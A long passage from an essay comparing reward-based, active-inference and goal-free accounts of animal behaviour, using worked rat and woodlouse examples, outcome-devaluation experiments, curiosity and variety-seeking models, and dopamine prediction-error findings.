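Suppose exactly one of two spouts has water on each visit, and it is the left one 80% of the time. A rat that knows these odds and values a drink at 1 on either side will value turning left at 0.8 and turning right at 0.2. A second rat thinks the odds are 50:50 but values a drink on the left at 1.6 and one on the right at 0.4. It also values the turns at 0.8 and 0.2, so it makes the same choices as the first.

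In general, the expected value of an act a is Σ p(s)u(s,a), where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(s,a) is the value of doing a in that state. Multiplying each p(s) by any positive number c(s) and dividing u(s,a) by the same number leaves the products unchanged. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, we can divide them by their total. This scales the value of every act by the same factor, so the acts keep their order. If the rat uses the softmax rule, adjusting β to offset the scaling also keeps its choice probabilities the same.

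New evidence may not expose the difference between the rats. Suppose both hear a drip from the left, which is five times as likely if the water is there. The rat with accurate beliefs now values the left and right turns at 0.952 and 0.048, and the other values them at 1.333 and 0.067, so the ratio is 20 to 1 for both. If they always take the better turn, they will keep making the same choice however much evidence of this kind they get. With the softmax rule and the same β, they go left with probabilities of 0.880 and 0.942, but an observer could attribute the difference to a change in how carefully the rat is choosing.

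To rule out the rat with 50:50 beliefs, an observer has to assume something about its values or its learning. The observer can reasonably assume that a drink is worth the same at two identical spouts, or that a rat has roughly learned the odds after hundreds of visits. The assumption about value would be less safe if one arm smelled of cat. Either assumption comes from the observer rather than the data, much as Bennett argued that one has to know an animal's beliefs to infer its desires.

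### What the complete class theorem proves

People often cite the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, as proof that utilities and probabilities are interchangeable. The theorem is narrower than that. It starts with a fixed loss function, which specifies how bad each act is in each state. It then considers decision rules, which tell an agent what to do after each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, such as finite numbers of states, observations and acts, every admissible rule is the best rule for an agent with some prior belief about the states. (In more general settings, some admissible rules are only limits of such Bayesian rules.)

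The drip gives a small example. Its probabilities are the same as before, 0.5 if the water is on the left and 0.1 if it is on the right. Missing the water costs 1 and finding it costs 0. The rat could follow four simple rules:

| Rule | Chance of missing water on the left | Chance of missing water on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 |
| Go left after a drip, right after silence | 0.5 | 0.1 |
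| Go right after a drip, left after silence | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The bottom rule is inadmissible, because following the drip does just as well when the water is on the left and much better when it is on the right. Each of the other rules is best for some prior. A rat should always go left if it starts more than about 64% confident that the water is on the left, always go right if it is less than about 17% confident of that, and follow the drip if its confidence is in between.

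For a given loss, the theorem supplies a prior, and often a whole range of them, but it doesn't turn the loss into a prior. The prior is a belief about where the water is, not a preference distribution over drinks and dry spouts. The exponential formula does convert utilities into probabilities, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

If the loss isn't fixed, the theorem gives even less reason to attribute a particular belief to the rat. A rat with 50:50 beliefs should also always go left if missing a drink on the left is twice as bad as missing one on the right. An observer who sees only the rule can't tell this rat from one that is 80% confident about the left and minds both losses equally.

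*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* states the theorem for a given cost function and concludes that a system minimising that cost can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some generative model and prior. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but not that the system represents it.

### Is the choice a matter of taste?

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argue that active inference is compatible with the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They respond to the worry that its mathematics has no term called "desire" by distinguishing models of movement from models of decisions. A model of how an arm reaches a cup may not need desires, but the decision models contain terms that encode what the agent wants and how much it wants it.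 They illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

The rat's preference distribution represents water as what it wants, and the 9 to 1 ratio measures how strongly. Junker and colleagues also find desires in these models, but they use this to argue against the claim that active inference needs only beliefs. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer instead think active inference could refine everyday psychology by separating the drive for information from the drive for reward and by making its predictions quantitative.

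Abram Demski, who works on theories of rational agency, goes further towards treating the two approaches as one. He notes that predictive processing can be extended to action in several ways, at least one of which can reproduce expected utility planning perfectly. He sees neither formalism as better for predicting what people do, so the choice between them is largely a matter of theoretical taste.

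That seems right for the versions that match exactly. It doesn't apply to the risk-only rat, because no reward for water alone can explain its choices in the three-armed maze. Two models that match in every choice can also differ in mechanism. For example, the model-free and model-based rats make the same choices until someone fouls the water, but they use different mechanisms to make them.

The same is true of some pairs of reward and inference models. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as keeping a biased model of the world that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". Sweeney and colleagues instead keep the preferences in a separate distribution, so the agent's forecasts can stay accurate. A rat with biased forecasts might turn left as often as a rat with accurate ones, but it would expect water more often than it finds any.

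Other differences are harder to locate in an animal. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, point out that reinforcement learning treats reward as part of the environment, so each new environment has to supply its own. An active inference agent keeps its preferences when its environment changes. This difference matters to an engineer building an agent, but much less to a rat, because the rat already brings its thirst to any maze.

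Brain recordings may not distinguish a reward from its exact translation either. A neuron that fires in proportion to βR also fires in proportion to ln P*, apart from a constant. If researchers found such a neuron, reward theorists would say it signals how much a drink is worth, inference theorists would say it signals the log probability of a preferred outcome, and both would be correct.

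## The case that no goal is represented at all

When Karl Friston was eight, he watched woodlice in a sunny garden for half an hour and decided that they collected in the shade only because they moved faster in the sun, not because they were looking for shade. He later described this as his first version of the free energy principle. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who quotes the story on his blog, Slate Star Codex, takes the principle to be a formal way of explaining goal-directed behaviour without the concept of a goal. But woodlice that follow this rule need neither rewards nor predictions, so they also support a more radical view, that behaviour can look goal-directed when nothing in the animal represents a goal.

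### Why woodlice collect in the shade

Suppose half of a walled yard is in the sun and half is in the shade. A woodlouse wanders at random, at 4 centimetres per second in the sun and 1 centimetre per second in the shade. Over a long period, it must cross the line between sun and shade equally often in each direction. A faster woodlouse reaches the line more often, so the number of times it leaves each half is proportional to the time it spends there multiplied by its speed. The time in the sun multiplied by 4 must therefore equal the time in the shade multiplied by 1. The woodlouse spends 80% of its time in the shade, so out of a hundred woodlice, about 80 will be there at any moment. How often they turn doesn't matter, provided that they turn in random directions and change speed as soon as they cross the line.

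An observer could describe the same woodlouse as having a preference distribution of 0.8 for shade and 0.2 for sun, or as receiving a reward that is higher in the shade by ln 4. Both descriptions give the correct 80%, but only because the observer derived them from that figure. They are less useful for predicting what the woodlouse will do if someone puts it in the sun, just outside the shade. An animal that wanted shade and knew where to find it would walk straight there, but this woodlouse is as likely to walk away from the shade as towards it.

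### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed imaginary machines that do head straight for things. The simplest one in his book *Vehicles* (1984) has one sensor connected to one motor, so it speeds up where it is warm and slows down where it is cold, much like the woodlice. Others have two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each of two wheels, so they can steer.

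Suppose that light reaching each sensor slows the wheel on the same side, so that the wheel's speed is 10 minus the brightness. A lamp to the left gives a brightness of 6 at the left sensor and 4 at the right. The left wheel then turns at 4 and the right wheel at 6, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. As the vehicle gets closer, both wheels slow, and it stops in front of the lamp. If someone swaps the wires, the same lamp makes the vehicle turn right and drive away.

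Braitenberg gave his vehicles' behaviour names such as "fear", "aggression" and "love", which an observer who couldn't see the wiring might well use. He also argued that people who infer a mechanism from behaviour tend to imagine one more complicated than the real one. If someone pushes the vehicle off course, it will turn back towards the lamp, but it has no representation of being at the lamp. Persistence and self-correction are therefore not enough to show that an animal represents a goal.

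The wiring could even imitate thirst. If the vehicle had humidity sensors, a water tank and a gauge that weakened the connection between the sensors and the wheels as the tank filled, it would approach water when the tank was low and ignore it when the tank was full. Rats are harder to imitate, because the vehicle's gauge would take effect at once, whereas the rats in the sugar-solution experiment had to drink the solution while thirsty before thirst made them work harder for it.

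### Habits without value

Another argument for goal-free behaviour comes from habits. Many computational models treat a habit as model-free reinforcement learning. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without values* (2019), return to an older idea, that a stimulus can trigger a habit directly without the animal evaluating what will follow. Their model strengthens whichever action the animal has just taken. For the rat at the junction, a simple version is

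H ← H + α(a − H)

Here H is the strength of the habit of turning left, and a is 1 if the rat has just turned left and 0 if it has turned right. This is the equation for learning a value, with the reward replaced by a record of what the rat did. If α is 0.1, ten left turns in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.65, whether or not the rat finds any water.

A rat that learned only by this equation would strengthen whichever turn it happened to take, whether or not it led to water. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues therefore combine the habit learner with a goal-directed system that learns values. Every action strengthens the corresponding habit, including actions chosen by the goal-directed system, so a turn that the rat keeps taking to get water can become one it takes regardless of the water.

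In the simulation, one action was rewarded half the time and the other never, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. As the simulated animal formed a habit of choosing the first action, goal-directed control gradually lost influence over its choices. After the swap, the goal-directed system soon learned that the second action was now better, and it regained some influence. The habit learner kept favouring the first action long afterwards, and changed only once the animal was consistently choosing the second.

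The model reproduces several findings about habits, including animals' tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of the results. Miller and colleagues also note that habits and goal-directed actions depend on separate brain circuits, while model-free and model-based learning use largely the same ones, mostly those associated with goal-directed action. This suggests that model-free learning is the wrong model of a habit. Some researchers have since reported dopamine signals that track actions rather than value.

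The theory removes value from established habits but still uses it to explain how they start. A rule of repeating successful turns and switching after unsuccessful ones could replace the goal-directed system and so remove value altogether. Repetition could then turn the rule's choices into a habit, and the rat would have learned where to go without ever representing a drink as worth having.

### Dennett's reason to attribute goals anyway

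The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people can be right to attribute goals to a system without knowing anything about its mechanism. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he compares ways of predicting what a system will do. One can calculate from its physics, assume that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock, or treat it as a rational agent, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. The observer then works out what the system ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This is by far the easiest way to predict what a good chess program will do. An opponent who assumes that the program wants to win and can see a winning move will usually predict its move correctly without knowing anything about its code.

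Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. This doesn't make everything an agent, because saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that people didn't already know. Saying that the woodlice want shade predicts where they will be on a sunny afternoon but gets their paths wrong, while the rule about speed predicts both. Saying that a rat wants water is much more useful, because it suggests what the rat will do if someone moves the water or blocks the usual path.

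Some philosophers think that predictive success is too weak a standard. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, and argued that it would have no intelligence. If he is right, the same could be said of a rat whose behaviour came from a long enough list of rules, even if an observer could predict that behaviour well by attributing desires to the rat.

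Both sides can agree that a rat wants water in Dennett's sense and still disagree about whether anything in its head represents the water or its value. The claim that nothing does is about the mechanism, and experimenters have found a way to test it.

### Making the food unattractive

In the test, called outcome devaluation, an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, without letting the animal press the lever. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, which no longer produces food, and counts the presses.

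If pressing the lever is only a response strengthened by past rewards, the animal should press as much as it did before the food became unpleasant. Pressing has never brought it unpleasant food, and it receives no food during the test, so it can't learn from the consequences of pressing that the food has lost its value. It can respond to the change only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

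Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two types of food, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that they got for free. The rats received the two types on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. The experimenters then taught half of the rats to avoid the food they had earned and the other half to avoid the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by giving a rat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick.

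In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. A general loss of appetite, or a dislike of the place where they had eaten, should have affected both groups, because both had learned to dislike a food they knew from the experiment. Adams and Dickinson also checked, in later tests where pressing produced food again, that the two aversions were about equally strong. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that this difference between the groups would be expected if the rats pressed because they knew that pressing produced the pellets.

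A sceptic might reply that the rats didn't know what pressing the lever did. Perhaps they had come to associate the lever with the pellets, and seeing it was enough to put them off pressing. This would weaken the claim that the rats understood their action, but the lever could have this effect only if it activated some representation of the pellets.

A rule such as "press less if the food that comes from this lever has made you sick" would also pass the test without mentioning a goal. To follow it, a rat would have to keep track of which food comes from which lever and whether that food is still good to eat. This is a representation of the outcome and its current worth, even if the theorist calls it an internal state. Neither the rat that only repeats successful turns nor the habit learner has such a representation. The model-free rat also fails the test, because its stored value for pressing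 stays the same until it presses again.

### When pressing becomes a habit

The rats didn't completely stop pressing after the devaluation. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's later recollection that some pressing seemed unaffected by the food's new value, and that he and Adams suspected it was habitual. A goal-directed process and a habitual one could therefore both contribute to how much the same rat presses.

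The amount of training seems to change the balance between them. *Investigating habits*, a review of the field, describes an early experiment by Adams in which moderately trained animals pressed less after the devaluation. Later work found that after much more training, called overtraining, rats may keep pressing for a food they would refuse to eat. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when a rat stops experiencing a connection between its pressing and the food, whatever the number of presses. This happens once the rat settles into a steady rate, because it no longer sees what happens when it presses more or less. In support, he noted that habits also form after little training if extra presses make little difference to how much food arrives.

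Overtrained rats are the best evidence for goal-free behaviour in an animal that can also pursue goals. They keep pressing a lever after its food reward has been devalued, but this doesn't show which goal-free mechanism they use, or even that the mechanism works without value. A model-free learner, which relies on stored action values, would press just as persistently.

The effect of overtraining has also proved hard to reproduce in people. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single laboratory study had found the effect and that two larger studies failed to replicate it. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported that they had failed five times to induce habits. Four laboratories then ran a joint preregistered experiment, with methods fixed in advance, and found no statistical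 evidence that more training made people's behaviour more habitual. There are exceptions, such as *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. Recent results in animals also conflict.

People clearly have habits outside the laboratory, so the problem may lie in the experiments. Nebe and colleagues suggest that the training is usually too short, and that the test makes the change in value so obvious that people stop to think. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined seemingly habitual behaviour with other tests and consistently found that people had knowledge of the outcomes that could have controlled it. Reduced responding after devaluation is therefore good evidence that an animal represents the outcome, but unchanged responding is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the animal may represent the outcome and fail to use it.

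Nebe and colleagues tried to separate the effects of repetition and value directly. They trained people for several days on two new tasks. One task varied how often people chose each option independently of how much reward it gave. In the other, people chose options as instructed and received no reward. Choosing an option more often during training led to a stronger habit in the later test. This supports the main idea of *Habits without values*, that repetition can strengthen an action by itself. However, the new measures were only weakly related to the older ones based on value, and none of the laboratory measures matched people's reports of their habits in daily life. Repetition may therefore have produced something different from the persistence seen in overtrained rats.

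### What kind of worth?

Adams and Dickinson's result rules out a completely goal-free account of their rats, but it doesn't favour rewards over preferences. As with the foul water, a theorist can either lower the reward for a pellet from 1 to −1 or swap the preferences for getting a pellet and getting none. If pressing always produces a pellet, either change cuts the probability of pressing from 90% to 10%. Either model could also include a habit of pressing that the aversion doesn't affect. If the habit controlled half of the rat's choices and produced a press in 90% of them, the overall probability would fall only to 50%, leaving some of the unexplained pressing that Dickinson described.

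Active inference has its own version of this division. Miller and colleagues describe a simulated agent in a T-maze that at first doesn't know which arm holds the reward, so it checks a cue before choosing. After about 20 trials with the reward in the same place, the agent is confident enough to go straight there. It also learns which moves it usually makes by observing its own behaviour. It can eventually repeat those moves without using its model of the maze, and devaluing the reward then has no effect on them. Reward theorists and inference theorists can therefore both explain why some rats pass the devaluation test and others fail it.

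The test is harder for an inference theory that has only beliefs, because it is a laboratory version of Klein's contaminated-water example. A theorist who says the rats press because they firmly predict that they will eat pellets has to explain why sickness weakens that prediction when hunger doesn't.

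## Whether hunger and curiosity are ends or means

Adams and Dickinson's rats cared whether the pellets were good to eat, but the experiment doesn't show whether they wanted the pellets for their own sake or for something that eating leads to. Theorists disagree about this, and even more about curiosity. Some think an animal explores because exploring leads to food. Others think it eats to reduce its uncertainty, or so that it can keep exploring.

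### Cutting the link

An experimenter can test whether an animal pursues something as an end or as a means by breaking the link between that thing and what it leads to. Once the animal has learned that the link is gone, the experimenter checks whether it still pursues the thing. Suppose pressing a lever rings a bell, and water always follows. The experimenter turns off the water but leaves the bell connected. A rat that rang the bell only to get water should eventually stop, while a rat that likes the bell itself should carry on.

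Slow learning can make a means look like an end. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes primary rewards, which evolution has built into the animal, from secondary rewards, which the animal learns to value because they predict primary ones. Suppose a rat hears a bell one step before it gets a drink of water worth 1. Temporal difference learning with a discount of 0.9 gives the bell a value of 0.9. Once the water stops, each ring reduces that value by a fraction equal to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the value halves about every 7 rings, but at 0.01 it takes about 69. At the slower rate, the bell still has 82% of its value after 20 rings, and an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the rat valued the bell as an end.

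The rat could also keep pressing out of habit. It would be better evidence if a rat had heard the bell hundreds of times without getting water, no longer ran to the spout at the sound, and still learned a new action to ring the bell.

The test can also make an end look like a means. A rat that explores a room purely out of curiosity will stop once it knows the room, whatever has happened to the food supply, so an experimenter testing curiosity has to keep providing new things to discover. If something is both an end and a means, cutting the link between it and the further end should weaken the pursuit without stopping it.

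Theorists have proposed several orderings of hunger and curiosity, and the test should give a different result for each:

| What the animal wants for itself | What it wants as a means | What happens when the link is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water and other rewards | Knowledge | It stops exploring |
| Less uncertainty | Food | It loses interest in food that resolves no uncertainty |
| A varied future | Food | It loses interest in food that it doesn't need to keep going |
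| Both food and knowledge | Neither | It pursues each even when it doesn't lead to the other |

### What evolution selects and what the animal wants

Reward theories usually treat curiosity as a means to reward. The squirrel in Silver and colleagues' example needs no separate reward for learning about its wood, because what it learns helps it find nuts. But "curiosity serves reward" can mean either that curious animals left more offspring or that an animal explores today because it expects to find food. The first claim is about reproductive success and the second is about the animal's own ends, so one could be true without the other.

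Singh and colleagues gave each simulated animal a reward that it learned from and a fitness score that it never saw. They then searched for the reward function that produced the highest fitness.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations changed only between lifetimes. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for each time step on which it wasn't hungry, and eating prevented hunger for one step. Water added nothing to its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

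The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, and measured the average fitness that each produced over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent got 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents rewarded too much for not being thirsty spent too little time eating.

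So for the most successful agents, avoiding thirst was an end in itself, although water was only a means to fitness. This probably helped them learn faster. The agents used Q-learning, a form of model-free learning that finds the best behaviour for any reward if it has unlimited experience. In theory, an agent rewarded only for eating would therefore learn to drink too. But it would have to learn that drinking makes later eating possible, which might take much of its life. A penalty for thirst gives it immediate feedback. An agent that could plan ahead using a model of how thirst works would need the penalty less, so the best reward depends on how the agent learns as well as on its environment.

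The second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent could get food from two boxes only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step, while the box was half open. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on fitness had to start learning about the boxes then.

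By the test above, opening boxes was an end for this agent. It kept opening them even though they had never contained food, so it couldn't have been acting on an old association. The experiment shows that evolution could favour curiosity as an end. It doesn't show that animals evolved curiosity this way, since the researchers found the rewards by exhaustive search in a very simple world. Singh and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that animals don't explore merely because exploring has satisfied a bodily need before.

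*The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, by Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein, gives a related explanation of why people want to understand things. To work out how useful a piece of knowledge will be, a person would have to consider every future occasion on which it might help, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially the further ahead they look. Someone who learned only what they could show to be useful would learn too little. The brain avoids the calculation by rewarding understanding directly, much as governments fund basic research without knowing what it will lead to.

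For this to work, the brain needs a way to measure understanding that doesn't depend on usefulness. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that it may measure how much a discovery compresses what a person already knows. The string "GNIKAMESNES" takes eleven letters to store, but anyone who notices that it is "sensemaking" backwards can store it as one familiar word and an instruction to reverse it. If each letter, word and instruction counts as one unit, that saves nine. The person can enjoy the saving without having any use for the string. How the brain would measure compression is still an open question.

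### Does hunger serve certainty?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who retold the woodlice story, discusses a reading of Friston in which people have only one basic drive, to reduce uncertainty. On this reading, hunger is a prediction of a full mouth, which eating makes true. The idea came from an interview in which Friston said that creatures act to "resolve uncertainty" and gave the example of turning on the light in a dark room. Alexander found it so surprising that he checked it with a neuroscientist, who said he hadn't misunderstood.

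Alexander's main doubt is about why some uncertainties are much more compelling than others. Many people badly want to know what a relationship with a particular attractive person would be like, but hardly anyone wants to know the middle letter of the Bible.

Suppose a rat gets identical pellets at the same time every day, until it knows exactly when they will come and how they will taste. Eating them now resolves almost no uncertainty about the world, so a rat that ate only to reduce uncertainty should lose interest. But a hungry rat would keep eating. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar objection to theories in which only prediction matters, since people also care about eating, sleeping and finding mates.

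Uncertainty is different from surprise. A rat that is certain to starve has no uncertainty about its future, although that future is very surprising given its fixed prediction of being well fed. A defender could reply that the uncertainty is about the rat's body, whose state conflicts with that prediction, but this conflict is surprise, not uncertainty. The rat eats because it predicts that it will be well fed, and being well fed is then an end in its own right.

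### Accurate predictions or new knowledge

Abram Demski thinks the choice between active inference and expected utility is largely a matter of taste, but he doubts that a theory based on avoiding surprise can capture curiosity. He bases this doubt on *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which compares an agent that seeks accurate predictions with one that seeks knowledge. As Demski describes them, the two have exactly opposite goals, because the first dislikes surprises and the second likes them. The accuracy-seeker gathers some information but eventually tries to get rid of every source of novelty, while the knowledge-seeker keeps trying new things forever.

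Demski thinks people behave more like the knowledge-seeker, and that evolution probably made other animals that way too. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add a reward for novelty because it helps the system find better behaviour, and much the same problem arises in evolution. He accepts that experienced animals spend most of their time in familiar places, but explains this as a side effect of learning. An animal returns to places where it has found food, so those places become familiar. This is also a good answer to the claim that rewards are just states an animal visits frequently, because it says the animal visits them frequently due to the reward.

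The usual reply is that an agent minimising expected free energy also favours actions it expects to provide information. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats this preference for information as a general form of curiosity.

An example with three lamps shows how this differs from both of Ring and Orseau's agents. The rat can visit one lamp at a time, knows how all three work and doesn't care whether a lamp is on or off:

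- The first lamp is always off.
- The second shows whether a spout behind glass contains water, which it does on 80% of visits. The rat can't reach the spout.
- The third turns on at random half the time.

An agent that disliked surprise would choose the first lamp, which never surprises it. An agent that liked surprise would choose the third, where the average surprise is 1 bit, compared with 0.72 bits at the second. It would watch a random lamp forever and learn nothing from it. An agent that wanted information about the hidden spout would choose the second lamp, which provides 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats. A rat that minimised expected free energy would visit the second lamp 45% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time.

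So the reply succeeds against the claim that active inference agents must be accuracy-seekers, but such agents wouldn't necessarily keep trying new things forever. In a world that never changes, they have less and less to learn, and the credit for information shrinks towards zero. Friston accepts this consequence and describes boredom as what remains once there is nothing left to find out. Whether animals are more like this agent or Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker depends on what they do once they have learned all they can, which Demski's argument doesn't settle.

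### Two ends at once

The rat that checks the second lamp can't use what it learns, because the spout is behind glass, but it will keep checking because the spout's contents change from visit to visit. By the test, information is an end for this rat. Water is also an end, because the rat's preference for water doesn't depend on learning anything by drinking it.

*The value of uncertainty* (Pezzulo and Friston, 2019) describes active inference as a theory in which getting what one wants and reducing uncertainty are "on an equal footing", as primary determinants of behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the reading Alexander discusses, although Friston is the source of both. The difference may be partly a matter of wording. If "uncertainty" includes any expected departure from one's preferences, minimising expected free energy can be called reducing uncertainty, but the word then covers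 hunger as well as curiosity.

The terminology can also mislead in the other direction. *Predictive processing* (van Lieshout, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides expected free energy into intrinsic value, which comes from information, and extrinsic value, which it also calls instrumental. The equation adds the two parts together, so the extrinsic part isn't a means to anything else.

A theory that treats hunger and curiosity as equally basic ends does not have to explain either one by the other, but it makes more assumptions than a theory with a single basic drive.

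### Variety as the end

A more radical proposal is that rewards are a means to activity. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) suggest that animals try to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and states open to them, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. On this view, an animal eats because it would otherwise run out of energy and be unable to do anything else.

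Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues measure variety by entropy, and prove that it is the only measure that meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the total for a path is the sum of the totals for its parts. At each step, the agent gets credit for the entropy of its choice of action, so it gets more when it spreads its choices over many actions. A modeller can also credit it for the entropy of the states that follow, with an adjustable weight.

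If only actions count and each action has a certain result, the value of a state s is

V(s) = ln Σ e^(γV(s′))

The sum runs over the available actions, s′ is the state each action leads to, and γ discounts the future. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(γV(s′)). A dead agent has only one available action, staying dead, so its value is 0.

Suppose that a rat can only eat or wander. Eating always leaves it full. Wandering makes a full rat hungry and kills a hungry one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, being full has a value of 4.98 and being hungry 4.49. The rat eats 61% of the time when full and 99% of the time when hungry. An observer would say that the hungry rat wants food, but food is only a means of staying alive. If the rat no longer needed food to survive, it would eat and wander equally often.

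The agent still maximises a number, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call an intrinsic reward. The theory therefore still relies on reward maximisation, but it assigns no reward to food, water or survival.

In one simulation, an agent that sought variety moved around a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. It stored energy and used it to visit all four rooms, but went almost directly to food when its energy was low. A second agent was rewarded for food and sometimes acted at random, with the amount of randomness set so that both agents survived equally long. This second agent spent most of its time near one food source. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. A mouse that sought variety went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

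In simulations, agents built to seek variety also eat and flee when they need to, without any reward for doing so. This is more interesting than their more variable behaviour, which is unsurprising given their design. The simulations don't show that real animals eat for the sake of variety. The theory also leaves open whether the agent gets credit for varied states as well as varied actions. If it does, a room where its movements have random results can attract it, although more far-sighted agents tend to avoid the room because they can't reliably get food there.

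*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared this kind of agent with one that minimised expected free energy. Both agents lived on a 5×5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. They used one unit of energy per step, gained 15 from a meal and could store up to 30. At each step, each source had a 20% chance of switching between full and empty. Agents could see whether a source had food only when they were at it. The active inference agent's only preference among states was to avoid running out of energy.

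The agent that sought variety moved back and forth between the sources, while the active inference agent mostly stayed near one. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote adjusted the active inference agent to survive about as long as the other agent and choose about as randomly. It then travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the other agent. Making its choices more consistent helped it live longer but kept it in a smaller area. The spread of its time fell from the equivalent of 15 equally used squares to only two.

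The active inference agent stays at home even though it values information. A source it checked one step ago has a 20% chance of having changed, so checking again provides 0.50 nats of information. After a long absence, the other source is equally likely to be full or empty, so checking it provides 0.69 nats. To gain the extra 0.19 nats, the agent would have to cross seven squares where it learns nothing about either source. Rewarding information therefore doesn't always make an agent explore. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that this agent would explore more widely in a world where it could learn something in many places.

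Kiefer argues that the variety-seeking agent has a hidden goal. It behaves as if it wanted to survive because the modeller has defined actions and states so that a dead agent has nothing to do. In the example of the rat that eats or wanders, the rat has a reason to eat only because death is given a value of 0. If the modeller gave enough credit for varied states and counted each stage of decay as a new state, death might be worth more. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could reply that a corpse performs no actions, but requiring actions is also a choice about what should count.

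Kiefer describes the maximum occupancy principle as reversing the natural assumption that curiosity evolved as a means to reward. However, the simulations concern only what the agent pursues, so they are compatible with that assumption. Animals that loved variety for its own sake might have found more food and left more offspring, just as the agents that liked opening boxes were the first to eat. Testing whether a living rat eats in order to keep exploring would require measuring its appetite when eating no longer gives it anything more to do.

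## What experiments can tell the models apart

Experiments on learning can test the theories in more ways than recording a neuron's response to water, which can't distinguish a reward from the same reward rewritten as a log preference. Each theory implies that some brain signal should grow or shrink as an animal gains experience, and that interfering with the signal should change what the animal learns. Most of the relevant experiments concern dopamine.

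### A response that moves to the cue

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the errors in temporal difference learning. At first the neurons fired in a burst when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

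If the juice is worth 1, the first drop produces a prediction error of 1. After learning, the cue has a value close to 1, so the juice produces an error close to 0, and if the juice doesn't come, the error is close to −1. The cue now produces the positive error because it arrives without warning. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, describe the match between the recordings and the theory as exceptional.

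Later experiments tested the match more strictly. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* cites monkey studies that found a quantitative match, and rat studies that briefly switched likely dopamine neurons on or off. One such test uses blocking. If a light already predicts food perfectly, a rat learns little about a tone played with it, because the food causes no prediction error. Stimulating the neurons when the food arrives makes the rat learn about the tone.

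So the firing of these neurons depends on more than how good a drink is. But an animal that predicted only the probability of juice would make the same errors: 1 at first, 0 after learning and −1 when the expected juice was missing. To find out whether the errors concern value, experimenters need to test events that have no value to the animal.

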